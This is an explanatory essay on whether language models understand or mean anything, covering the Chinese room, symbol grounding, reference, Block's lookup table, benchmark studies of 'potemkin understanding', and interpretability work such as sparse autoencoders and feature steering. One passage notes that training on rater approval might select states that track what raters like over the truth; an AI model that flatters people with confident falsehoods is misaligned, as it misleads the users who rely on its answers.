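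Searle replied by adding a ticker tape to the room, so that the man receives a stream of digits along with the Chinese characters. His rulebook tells him what to do with both. The digits come from a video camera, but he doesn't know that, and they give him more work without helping him understand the word for hamburger.

Fodor objected in 1980 that this shows only that a man shuffling papers is the wrong link between a symbol and a hamburger, not that every link would be wrong. He admitted that nobody knew what the right link was, and he later moved away from this version of the reply. The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that if Searle memorised the rules and started acting among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols meant.

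Searle's answer to the robot reply has the same fault as his answer to the systems reply, because it treats the man's ignorance as the ignorance of everything in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his notebooks without knowing what is going on. Nobody would hold him responsible. If the robot's actions are not his, then his ignorance of what the symbols mean is little evidence about what the robot's states are about. The robot reply still needs an account of which connections give symbols their meaning, and adding a camera does not provide one.

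### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this difficulty its usual name, the "symbol grounding problem". He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary without already knowing any language. Each string of shapes you look up leads only to more shapes. Unlike Searle, Harnad thought a machine could overcome this problem. He proposed connecting its symbols to representations of how things look and to the features it could use to sort those things into categories.

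Only some words need to be connected directly to things in the world. In a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, reports that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the other words in a dictionary. A person must learn some such set directly, for example by recognising apples and doing things with them, and can then learn the rest from definitions. Harnad uses this to explain how someone born blind can learn a great deal about colour from other people, since she understands their words through her own experience of other things. A model trained only on text has no such starting set, so in Harnad's view its words have meaning only for us. He thinks a robot that could recognise and handle enough things for itself might do better.

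Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Harnad's solution only connects representations with other representations. To show this, they imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A network trained on millions of these recordings learns to predict the next few seconds of someone's life. It associates the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but it has only processed data about footballs and has never interacted with one.

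This is a good argument against the view that adding pictures to the training data solves the problem, but it does not quite answer Harnad. He requires an ability to recognise and handle apples themselves, which the network in the example lacks. Still, he doesn't establish that every system must learn its first words this way. Dictionary definitions are circular, which shows that words need some connection to the world, but that connection might not have to come through the system's own senses and actions.

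### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the problem for language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands find telegraphs joined by an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps into the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the castaways write about, but it is very good at noticing which signals tend to follow which. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways in place of the other.

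At first she notices nothing. Then she asks how to build a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail here, since it has never come across coconuts or the materials for a catapult and cannot work out what would happen if someone put them together. Their argument about meaning has the following steps:

1. *Meaning connects words with something outside language.* Bender and Koller define it as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate.
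2. *A system trained only on text receives only the expressions.*
3. *Nobody can recover the relation from the expressions alone.* They call the attempt to reconstruct the intentions in this way "hopeless".
4. *Therefore, such a system cannot learn meaning.*

The prediction about the catapult has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, and they retold the story so that the castaways might never discover the octopus. But the argument doesn't depend on that discovery. If the premises are true, a perfect answer about the catapult would mean no more to the octopus than a bad one. It is still fair to ask why Bender and Koller expected a lack of meaning to show up in its answers.

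### Meaning from the connections between words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject premise 1. In a 2022 paper, they argued that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and that language models probably capture important parts of meaning in the same way. The word "unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns to point to. Someone who knows that a unicorn is a horse with one horn, and that a horned horse would be hard to stable safely, knows most of what there is to know about the word.

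Some experiments support the idea that relations between words carry information about things. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 examples of colour words paired with the numbers computers use for those colours. The model then produced good numbers for colour words that were not among the examples. It did something similar with directions in small text grids, even when the researchers rotated the grids. GPT-3 had learned from text alone, so text must contain a good deal of information about how colours and directions relate to one another.

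But the relations between directions in the rotated grids cannot settle which way is north, because north is opposite south and at right angles to east whichever way the grid is turned. The model needed examples to settle that. Similarly, many different networks of concepts could be internally consistent, and something has to make one of them about our world. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that relations account for part of meaning and that reference, the connection between a word and what it stands for, is another part. Their view then does not explain how a model's states come to be about horses.

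### Borrowing reference from other speakers

That connection may be easier to get than Harnad supposes. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare ants whose trail happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Yet Luke has never met Peano, and his only belief about him, which he got from a very short article, is wrong. If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted Luke's beliefs, Luke would be talking about Gödel.

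Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends largely on its history in a community of speakers. In Putnam's best-known example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water", but they are talking about different liquids. Putnam also observed that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech but still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they rely on experts to know the difference.

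Mandelkern and Linzen dispute premise 2 of the octopus argument. They argue that people have used the words in a model's training text to refer to things, and that this history connects the words to the world even if the model has no access to the world itself. They imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life confined to a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He learns to use the screen, and one day writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would take him to be talking about the chamber. If Izzy's words can refer despite his isolation, then isolation alone is no reason to think that a language model's words don't.

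But Luke and Izzy belong to a community of speakers, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model does. A model might need to intend to use "Peano" as other people use it. They think a very undemanding, unspoken intention is enough, the kind a small child has, but do not claim that models have it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) also take this condition seriously, and point out that Putnam himself required speakers to intend to refer to the same stuff as everyone else.

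*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that models have none of the intentions that meaning requires. Many expressions have several possible meanings, and the speaker's intention determines which one is correct. If a friend says she will meet you at the bank, whether you should go to the river or the cash machine depends on what she had in mind. This is a strong point about people, but for a model the important question is whether something inside it distinguishes the two kinds of bank and controls how the text continues. If so, it partly fills the role of an intention, though the model may not want anyone to understand.

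Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their conclusion covers only whether a model's words refer. They set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. A model's words could refer while the model's intentionality remained entirely derived, like that of the map. The word "Peano" in a library book refers to Peano, and so does the word in a photocopy of the page, but neither the paper nor the photocopier has any states about him.

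### Training as a source of function

In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies.

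Text can satisfy the information condition because what people write depends on what the world is like. The case for selection rests mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Developers reward accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how things are. Suppose a state inside the model helps it answer questions about Paris correctly because the state carries information about Paris. Training will tend to preserve the state for that reason, just as evolution preserved the frog's mechanism for catching flies. When the state leads to a false answer, it fails to perform its function, so the theory allows for mistakes.

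More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough, without fine-tuning. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game does better if its internal states track the pieces. If training preserves those states because they track the pieces, then they are about the board, even though the model has received only lists of moves.

This directly challenges premise 3, since training can connect a model to the world through the traces the world has left in text. It also answers the objection that the model's states are only about words, at least where success in training depends on the facts. Success does not always depend on them, because people who rate a chatbot's answers sometimes prefer a confident falsehood to an awkward truth. A state that survives training because it predicts what raters like would have the function of tracking their approval, and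 it might take a long investigation to find out which function a given state has.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu considers the problem still unsolved. One suspicion is that the model still only borrows its connection to the world from people. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on a blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argues that meaning comes from the people who write the training text, set the targets and interpret the results. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how a language model differs from an industrial controller, which engineers also adjust until its internal states produce the right behaviour.

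Stegemann is right that people provide the text and the targets, but that doesn't show that they also provide the content. A dog breeder decides which puppies to keep, but the dogs still smell rabbits for themselves. Kryszak's question is harder, because on this theory a controller, or even a thermostat, may well have a state that is about temperature, since engineers chose the part for the way it responds to heat. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they explicitly say that having states with content does not amount to having a mind or understanding a language. But then states that are about something become fairly common, and having them tells us little about whether a system understands.

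The blog post adds that the content of a model's internal states may not match human concepts. The model's training history is very different from ours, so a state that we label "horse" might track some other feature of the world that helps predict text about horses.

### Does aboutness require goals of one's own?

Many critics think all these accounts overlook that nothing matters to a language model. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets will starve, whereas a model that gives a wrong answer about Paris loses nothing. Evan Thompson and other philosophers who connect mind closely with life hold that things matter only to a living being, which must keep itself going. The argument against machines is roughly that a state is about something only if it can be right or wrong *for* the system that has it, which requires the system to have goals of its own. On this view, a machine's goals come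 from its developers and users, so its states are about things only for them.

AI agents, which use language models to carry out long tasks with tools, make the objection harder to assess. An agent booking a train ticket has a goal in the ordinary sense and may try another website if the first one fails, but the goal comes from a person who wants the ticket. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine whether language models have stable dispositions to act, using both theories like Dennett's and theories that require internal representations. They find some favourable evidence, particularly from settings modelled on game theory, but judge the data inconclusive.

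One reply is that a system's goals need not originate in that system. Dennett imagines someone who wants to be frozen until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot will need to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, so its builder makes it able to revise its plans and form new goals. Dennett argues that if the robot's states have only derived intentionality because it exists to serve the sleeper, then so do ours, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes. An opponent can answer that genes don't want anything and so have no purposes to give us. But then original intentionality arose from a process without purposes, and it is not obvious why training could not produce it too.

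Millikan's followers can reject an earlier step in the argument. They hold that a state must have a function to have content, but that the function need not serve anything the system wants. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, though no cell cares about edges. The critic will reply that the cells belong to an animal that needs to see where it is going, and that a language model has no comparable needs. That difference is real, but it does not explain why content requires needs when a history of selection can already account for both success and error.

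The lack of goals is a stronger objection to the idea that a model means something by what it writes. Someone who tells a friend that the train leaves at noon normally wants her to believe it, or at least intends to inform her. Millière and Buckner say that language models arguably lack stable intentions of this kind because they have no broader goals of their own, but that a model's words could refer to things without such intentions. A state inside the model might then be about the noon train even if the model was not trying to tell anyone about it.

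Newer robots are also trained on action. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics, which learns from images, language and records of movement together. Its training can therefore preserve an internal state because that state helps the robot change something in the room. Such a system comes closer to what Harnad asked for, but it still gets its tasks from people. It is also unclear what an agent's internal states belong to. An agent may consist of a language model, a store of notes, a planning program and several tools, and its record of the passenger's destination may be in the notes rather than in the model.

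## Lookup tables and test scores: what behaviour can show

Most people who decide that a chatbot understands them judge by its answers, without a theory of how its internal states come to be about anything. Philosophers have argued about this kind of evidence since at least 1950, when Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

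A short chat proves little, because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

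### The intelligence of a toaster

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block challenged the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. He asked whether a machine with that capacity would have to be intelligent.

Block imagined a large team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue like this for the whole hour without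 making a mistake.

In Block's view, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. He didn't require the processing to be like ours. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. But some ways of producing the right answers, such as looking them all up, involve no intelligence.

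Block argued that this is already part of how we think about intelligence. Suppose Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly. He moves second in one game and first in the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. Once we learn this, we stop treating his games as evidence of his intelligence, even though the moves are just as good.

Block replied that this argument doesn't rule out all intelligent machines, even though people build them. If engineers give a machine the ability to learn and solve problems, he argued, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is not her parents'. The table is different because someone on the team thought of every joke it makes.

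*Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. For example, a suitor who recites love poetry that a friend is whispering to him is not really answering the woman he is courting. This fairly describes what is wrong with the machine, but we must know about the friend to tell that the words are not the suitor's own. The friend's whispering is a fact about how the suitor produced the words, which is what Block said mattered.

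### A table larger than the universe

Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words and conversations only 100 words long, there are 1,000^100, or 10^300, possible strings. Most of them are nonsense, but if only one in 10^100 made sense, the table would still need 10^200 entries.

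A real conversation would require a much larger table. Block estimated 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed longer messages and arrived at about 10^17,500 points at which the machine might have to reply.

Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. A definition has to fit every possible case, so one possible machine that converses perfectly without intelligence is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as good conversation.

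McDermott doubts that even the imaginary table would be unintelligent. Suppose scientists write a program that models a whole human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by working out results in advance and storing them. Doing this for every possible conversation would produce Block's table, and McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the original program should grant them to this faster version too. That inference seems hasty. A printed table of logarithms stores the results of many calculations, but looking up an entry is not calculating. Similarly, if there was any thinking, it happened while the program was filling in the table.

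So Block's argument works against the definition. But people who are impressed by a chatbot are rarely defining intelligence. They are treating its answers as evidence of it, so it matters a great deal that the table cannot exist. Similarly, footprints in the sand are very good evidence that somebody walked along the beach, even though waves could conceivably have carved them.

A small language model stores about 8 billion (roughly 10^10) numbers. It will face only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, but its developers don't know which, so they cannot store replies to just those. If it replies sensibly to most of what people type, it must be using something much shorter than a list of replies. For instance, a table of all the sums of two ten-digit numbers would need about 10^20 entries, but a child who knows the 100 sums of single digits and how to carry can work out any of them.

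In McDermott's example, a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. Block's table needs separate sets of continuations for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program could instead store the name in one place and insert it when the judge asks. This saves an enormous amount of space, but McDermott points out that a few such tricks would hardly reduce the table's size of 10^17,500. To make the table manageable, programmers would have to solve serious problems in representing knowledge and following a conversation.

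Some researchers treat this kind of saving as the essence of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon said that the task of intelligence is to prevent searches from growing exponentially. Someone could therefore amend the definition Block attacked to require sensible replies without exponential growth in the resources needed. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the new requirement is about what happens inside the machine.

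Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes compression part of understanding. In his account, a system understands something about a subject when it has an internal model that captures real regularities in that subject and supports reliable predictions. A system that only memorises its examples has no such understanding, and other systems have it to different degrees. Compression alone is not enough, because a short rule may be a bad one. A pupil who answers every economics question with "supply and demand" has compressed the subject a great deal, but her answers will be right only some of the time.

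### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the sceptics' best-known phrase. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and a parrot repeats words without knowing what they mean.

If the phrase means that models repeat text they have seen, it is sometimes true. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner mention lawsuits, including one by the *New York Times*, over models that reproduced long stretches of copyrighted writing. They also compare a model whose training data included the exam questions to a student who found the answer key online. They therefore suggest assuming at first that a language model is only a version of Block's machine, and then seeing whether the evidence refutes this.

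In a well-known experiment that Freeborn describes, researchers trained neural networks on examples with random labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly, and they could only have memorised them because there was no rule to find. Yet networks of the same design, when trained on the real labels, also did well on examples they had never seen. So the fact that a network can memorise doesn't prove that it only memorises.

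Other experiments use artificial languages, so that researchers can be sure which combinations are new. In one, a network learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and is then tested on commands that combine the same words in new ways. Early networks did much worse on the new commands than on familiar ones. Several later networks, built on the same general design as today's language models, got most or all of the new commands right, though often with changes to the network or extra training data. The results show that this kind of network can learn to handle new combinations, but these were small networks trained for the task, so a particular chatbot may not have learned to do the same.

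A sceptic may say instead that models only use statistics about which words tend to follow which. But counting sequences has the same problem as Block's lookup table, which is that there are too many possible sequences. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^30 sequences of ten words, so people constantly write new ones, for which there are no counts. To continue a new sequence sensibly, a model has to treat it as similar to others, and it then matters whether the similarities it uses are superficial or relevant to the subject.

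Beckmann and Queloz cite research showing that language models memorise passages, learn the statistics of short sequences and exploit shallow correlations, but they argue that the models also contain more sophisticated mechanisms. So "parrot" may describe some of a model's answers well but not others. If "parrot" means that a model's words have no connection with the world, it adds nothing to Bender's argument about the octopus.

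### "It only predicts words"

Describing what a language model does at the lowest level does not settle whether it understands anything. Many people argue that it cannot, because it only predicts the next word or multiplies large tables of numbers. Millière and Buckner call this the *redescription fallacy*. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers hitting strings, and a brain could not think because it is only a lot of neurons firing.

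These descriptions are all true, but they leave out how the parts are organised. The argument also needs the premise that nothing fitting the low-level description could have the capacity in question. "It only predicts words" doesn't include such a premise, though Searle at least offered one when he argued that syntax is not enough for semantics.

A system that predicts the next word could continue the text "347 + 702 =" with "1049" in different ways. It could have stored that sum, or it could add the digits and carry where necessary. It could also guess that the answer is probably a number of about four digits and happen to pick the right one.

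Pointing out the fallacy shows that an argument is flawed, but it does not show that models understand. A broken piano and a working one are both sets of hammers hitting strings, so that description does not tell us whether a piano can play music.

### Going the whole hog

At the opposite extreme, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT and similar models have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them as placing ChatGPT "on par with humans" as a linguistic and cognitive agent. Most writers argue about one mental capacity at a time, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats the book as an exception because it defends all of them together except consciousness.

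Cappelen and Dever reject the practice of starting from a model's machinery or from a theory of the mind. They start from what anyone can observe, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. *Language models answer questions, make suggestions and do many other things of this kind.*
2. *These descriptions are literally true.* They are not metaphors or a game of pretend.
3. *Mental capacities are connected.* Answering a question implies knowing something, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending.
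4. *Therefore, language models have the whole range of these mental states, including understanding.*

Critics usually reply that models lack something essential, such as a body, a connection between words and the world, or intentionality of their own. Cappelen and Dever call these replies "Games of Lacks". They answer each by arguing either that models have the missing thing or that nobody needs it to think. They often point to how much people differ. For instance, a person who cannot move or see may understand a great deal, so it would be unfair to demand movement or sight from a machine.

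By the same argument, Block's machine would have beliefs and understanding, because it too would answer questions and make suggestions. Cappelen and Dever could say that it does not *really* answer questions. But then "answer" means more than producing a suitable reply, and nobody can tell just by reading ChatGPT's replies that it answers questions in that sense.

They have a better reply, since they describe their approach as evidential. The lookup table does not exist, and everything we know of that can discuss medicine, poetry and train timetables understands a good deal. The range of a model's abilities is therefore real evidence that it understands. The strength of that evidence depends on the third premise. People who can answer one kind of question about a subject can usually answer other kinds, but this may not be true of language models, and researchers can measure whether it is.

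### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) set out to do this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They named the problem after Potemkin villages, fronts said to have had nothing behind them.

An exam can test understanding with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions a *keystone* if no person could answer them all correctly while misunderstanding a concept. A system has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere. An exam designed for people is therefore a reliable test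 of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways that people do.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write text that followed the scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme. It recognised this when asked about the result.

To find out how common this is, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, they then asked it to say whether something was an example, to write an example under certain constraints, and to edit one so that it did or did not fit. Economics students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural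 scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum for signs of bias. The models often got these questions wrong:

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
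| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Guessing would give 50% in the classification column. Mancoridis and colleagues double the figures in that column so that guessing scores 1, and they report an overall rate of 0.55 on this scale.

They also tested whether models were consistent. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. The failures therefore have more than one cause. A model that contradicts itself has no stable view of the concept, while one that is consistently wrong may have a stable but mistaken view.

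The study gives good reason not to treat a correct definition as proof of understanding, since a definition is easy to memorise, like the pupil's answer about faulty wiring. But its formal definition of potemkin understanding is strict. A single misjudged example counts, and few people could sort every borderline poem or Reddit post correctly. The researchers judged that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes shown in the paper, but they did not give the same questions to a group of people. Some of the tasks also require other skills. Many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet could not write a tolerable one, and rhyme depends on sound, which a model trained on text has to work out from spelling and from what people write about pronunciation.

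The models also all date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated the study in print with models released in 2026. The percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the warning about using human exams does not depend on those percentages.

### Good explanations and bad repairs

Asking a system for a definition demands little of it, and we might trust it more if it could explain why a solution works (a domain explanation). In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether language models that give good explanations also act well, and vice versa.

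He calls an explanation *coherent* if its steps fit together, and *grounded* if the cause it names matches the changes he can measure. Someone whose car will not start might say that the battery is flat, so the starter motor has no power, so she should charge the battery. If the real problem is an empty tank, her explanation is coherent but not grounded. He asks separately whether the model's action improved the result.

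Chacón Sartori gave models two kinds of technical work. In the first, they tried to improve how a compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, worked. Much of what determines the result in that task is hidden. The models often made successful changes but gave the wrong reason for the success, and their rate of successful action was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of grounded explanation. In the second, they adjusted the settings used to train a neural network, where measurements reveal more of what is happening. They often identified the problem correctly but failed to fix it, and their rate of grounded explanation was 30 points higher than their rate of successful action. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have told from them which kind of failure had occurred.

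The total difference of 61 points is large, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 33 to 91, and Chacón Sartori says the result may not extend beyond these two kinds of work. He also does not claim that the difference in what the models could observe caused the gap. People show both patterns too. A mechanic who repairs an unfamiliar engine may describe the repair badly, and a doctor may correctly diagnose a disease she cannot cure. An explanation that plays no part in what a model does would, however, count against the model's understanding, so Chacón Sartori requires a proper connection between explanation and action, as well as coherence and grounding.

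### Why passing and failing are both ambiguous

Freeborn describes two natural reactions to the uneven performance of AI systems. People ask how a system could solve a very hard problem without understanding, and how it could fail at something easy if it understood anything. Both reactions assume that a system's abilities go together as a person's do. In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner describe a field that is still divided, with some researchers crediting models with human-like capacities and others with shallow pattern matching.

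Queloz and Beckmann argue that the assumption is unsafe because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to a model's answer at the same time. Several crude mechanisms may together produce a correct answer, and they may also outweigh a sound one and produce a wrong answer. Suppose a model scores 95% on a test of medical diagnosis. A doctor with a puzzling patient still doesn't know whether the model relied on shortcuts that will fail in this case. She could look at its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is causing the disease, which is what she is using the model to find out.

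Examiners can make memorising a very unlikely explanation of success by using new questions, changing details that should not affect the answer, and changing others that should. But such tests do not always identify the right explanation. Two networks might get full marks on every sum of two numbers below 1,000, although one has stored the million answers and the other adds the digits and carries. The network that stored the answers would fail on longer sums, but the other might fail too, for a reason that has little to do with arithmetic. GPT-3, for example, received "940" as a single token but "941" as the two tokens "9" and "41", which makes it hard to line up the digits. The two networks could then get the same marks on both tests, and somebody would have to examine how they arrived at their answers to tell them apart.

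## What researchers find inside language models: concepts, facts and procedures

Researchers have traced some of the answers language models give to particular internal computations. Beckmann and Queloz sort the findings into three levels. At the first, a model has an internal pattern that stands for one thing, such as a bridge, however a text describes it. At the second, links between these patterns match facts about the world, such as which city the bridge is in. At the third, a single procedure produces many related facts, as the rules of addition produce every sum. Beckmann and Queloz call each level a form of understanding, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

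### How to find a concept in a network

The search for meaningful patterns in neural networks is older than chatbots. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount that in 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus examined a network trained on photographs. Its early layers responded to edges and its deeper layers to more complex patterns. Others soon found single neurons in text networks that kept track of quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. (A neuron in this sense is a unit of the network that holds one number, its activation.)

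Most neurons in a large language model are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A model has to distinguish far more people, places and properties than it has neurons in a layer. The usual explanation is that it represents each of them as a pattern across many neurons, and that these patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes some interference, but patterns for things that rarely appear together, such as the Eiffel Tower and quantum physics, can share neurons without much harm.

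The activations in a layer form a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a direction in that space. When a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, the point moves along the bridge's direction, while other things in the text move it in other directions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use "feature" for the thing in the world that the direction stands for. Using the word both ways can make finding a direction sound like proof of what it stands for.

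To find features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. They run the language model on many texts and record the activations of one layer as lists of numbers. The autoencoder learns to reproduce each list after passing it through its own hidden layer, which is much wider than the layer it copies. Training also penalises it for using more than a few hidden units at a time, so it can't just copy the numbers across. The task is like listening to a chord and naming the few piano keys that would produce it. If this works, each hidden unit corresponds to one direction in the language model, and researchers read the texts that activate the unit most strongly to see what they have in common.

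Barez and colleagues list several faults in the method: hidden units that never become active, units that duplicate one another, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. An autoencoder may also split one feature into several narrower ones, depending on the experimenter's choices. Williams and colleagues doubt that splitting is a fault. Biologists study animals, organs and cells without asking which is the one true division of living things, and a network might also have several useful divisions. But this argument doesn't apply to a feature that disappears when the random start changes. For such a feature, researchers need separate evidence that the language model uses the direction they found.

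### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature is one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In a 2024 study, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They found millions of features, including this one. It became active when a text named or described the bridge, in several languages, and when the model received a picture of it. The team also checked whether the feature was for bridges or famous landmarks in general. It responded weakly to some similar things, but it reached its highest activations only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

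Even a perfect match of this kind would not show that the model uses the feature. The noise of a car rises and falls with its speed, but muffling the noise does not slow the car down. Similarly, any network that predicts text about the bridge well is likely to contain something that varies with whether the bridge is the subject. Beckmann and Queloz therefore adopt two conditions from the philosophers Cameron Yetman and Iwan Williams. A feature represents a thing only if:

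1. *It causes the relevant behaviour.* The feature must play a part in producing what the model reliably does in connection with that thing.
2. *The model exploits it for success.* The way the model uses the feature must help to explain why it does its task well.

Goldstein and Levinstein use an example from grammar to show how to test the first condition. Suppose a researcher thinks she has found the state that marks "these" as plural. She can change that state to singular and see whether the model then predicts "apple" as the next word instead of "apples".

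Templeton's team did something similar by holding the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, a technique called steering. Claude then began to bring every conversation round to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it had none. With the feature turned up, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and praised its own orange colour and towers.

This is good evidence for the first condition. It is weaker evidence for the second, because claiming to be a bridge doesn't help a chatbot succeed at a task, and ten times the normal maximum is far from ordinary use. A more direct test would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model got worse only at questions about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz can also point to how the feature arose, since a network that separates the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge has probably learned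 to do so because the difference helped it predict text. That makes exploitation likely, but it is a general argument about features, not a measurement of this one. Whether the feature is *about* the bridge also depends on which theory of content is right.

### How a model connects concepts into facts

To represent the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, a model needs a link between a feature for the player and a feature for basketball. Each layer of a language model has two parts that help make such links. The first, attention, brings information forward from earlier tokens. In "Michael Jordan plays", it can bring the information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The second, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on the information at one position. It can combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into the feature for the player, which then activates the feature for basketball. In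 practice, a fact is stored across many connections rather than in one strong connection between two neurons, and each connection helps to store many facts.

Researchers can trace these links in a particular answer by building an *attribution graph*. Queloz and Beckmann describe the method, which has roughly four steps:

1. *Train a replacement.* Researchers train a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the model's computation with units of its own. Only a few of these are active at once, and each tends to stand for one recognisable thing.
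2. *Measure the links.* For a single prompt, they calculate how much each active feature directly adds to the activation of every later one.
3. *Draw the graph.* Each feature becomes a point, and each contribution becomes a line between two points.
4. *Prune it.* The first version has millions of lines. Researchers cut it down to a much smaller graph that preserves most of the computation.

The finished graph leaves out a lot. Whatever the replacement network fails to reproduce goes into "error" terms that nobody can interpret. Pruning removes weak influences, though many of them might matter together. A single label may cover several features that people grouped because they seem to do the same job. The graph also describes only one answer to one prompt, so a slightly different question might produce a different graph. Researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing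 the original model.

### A diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku
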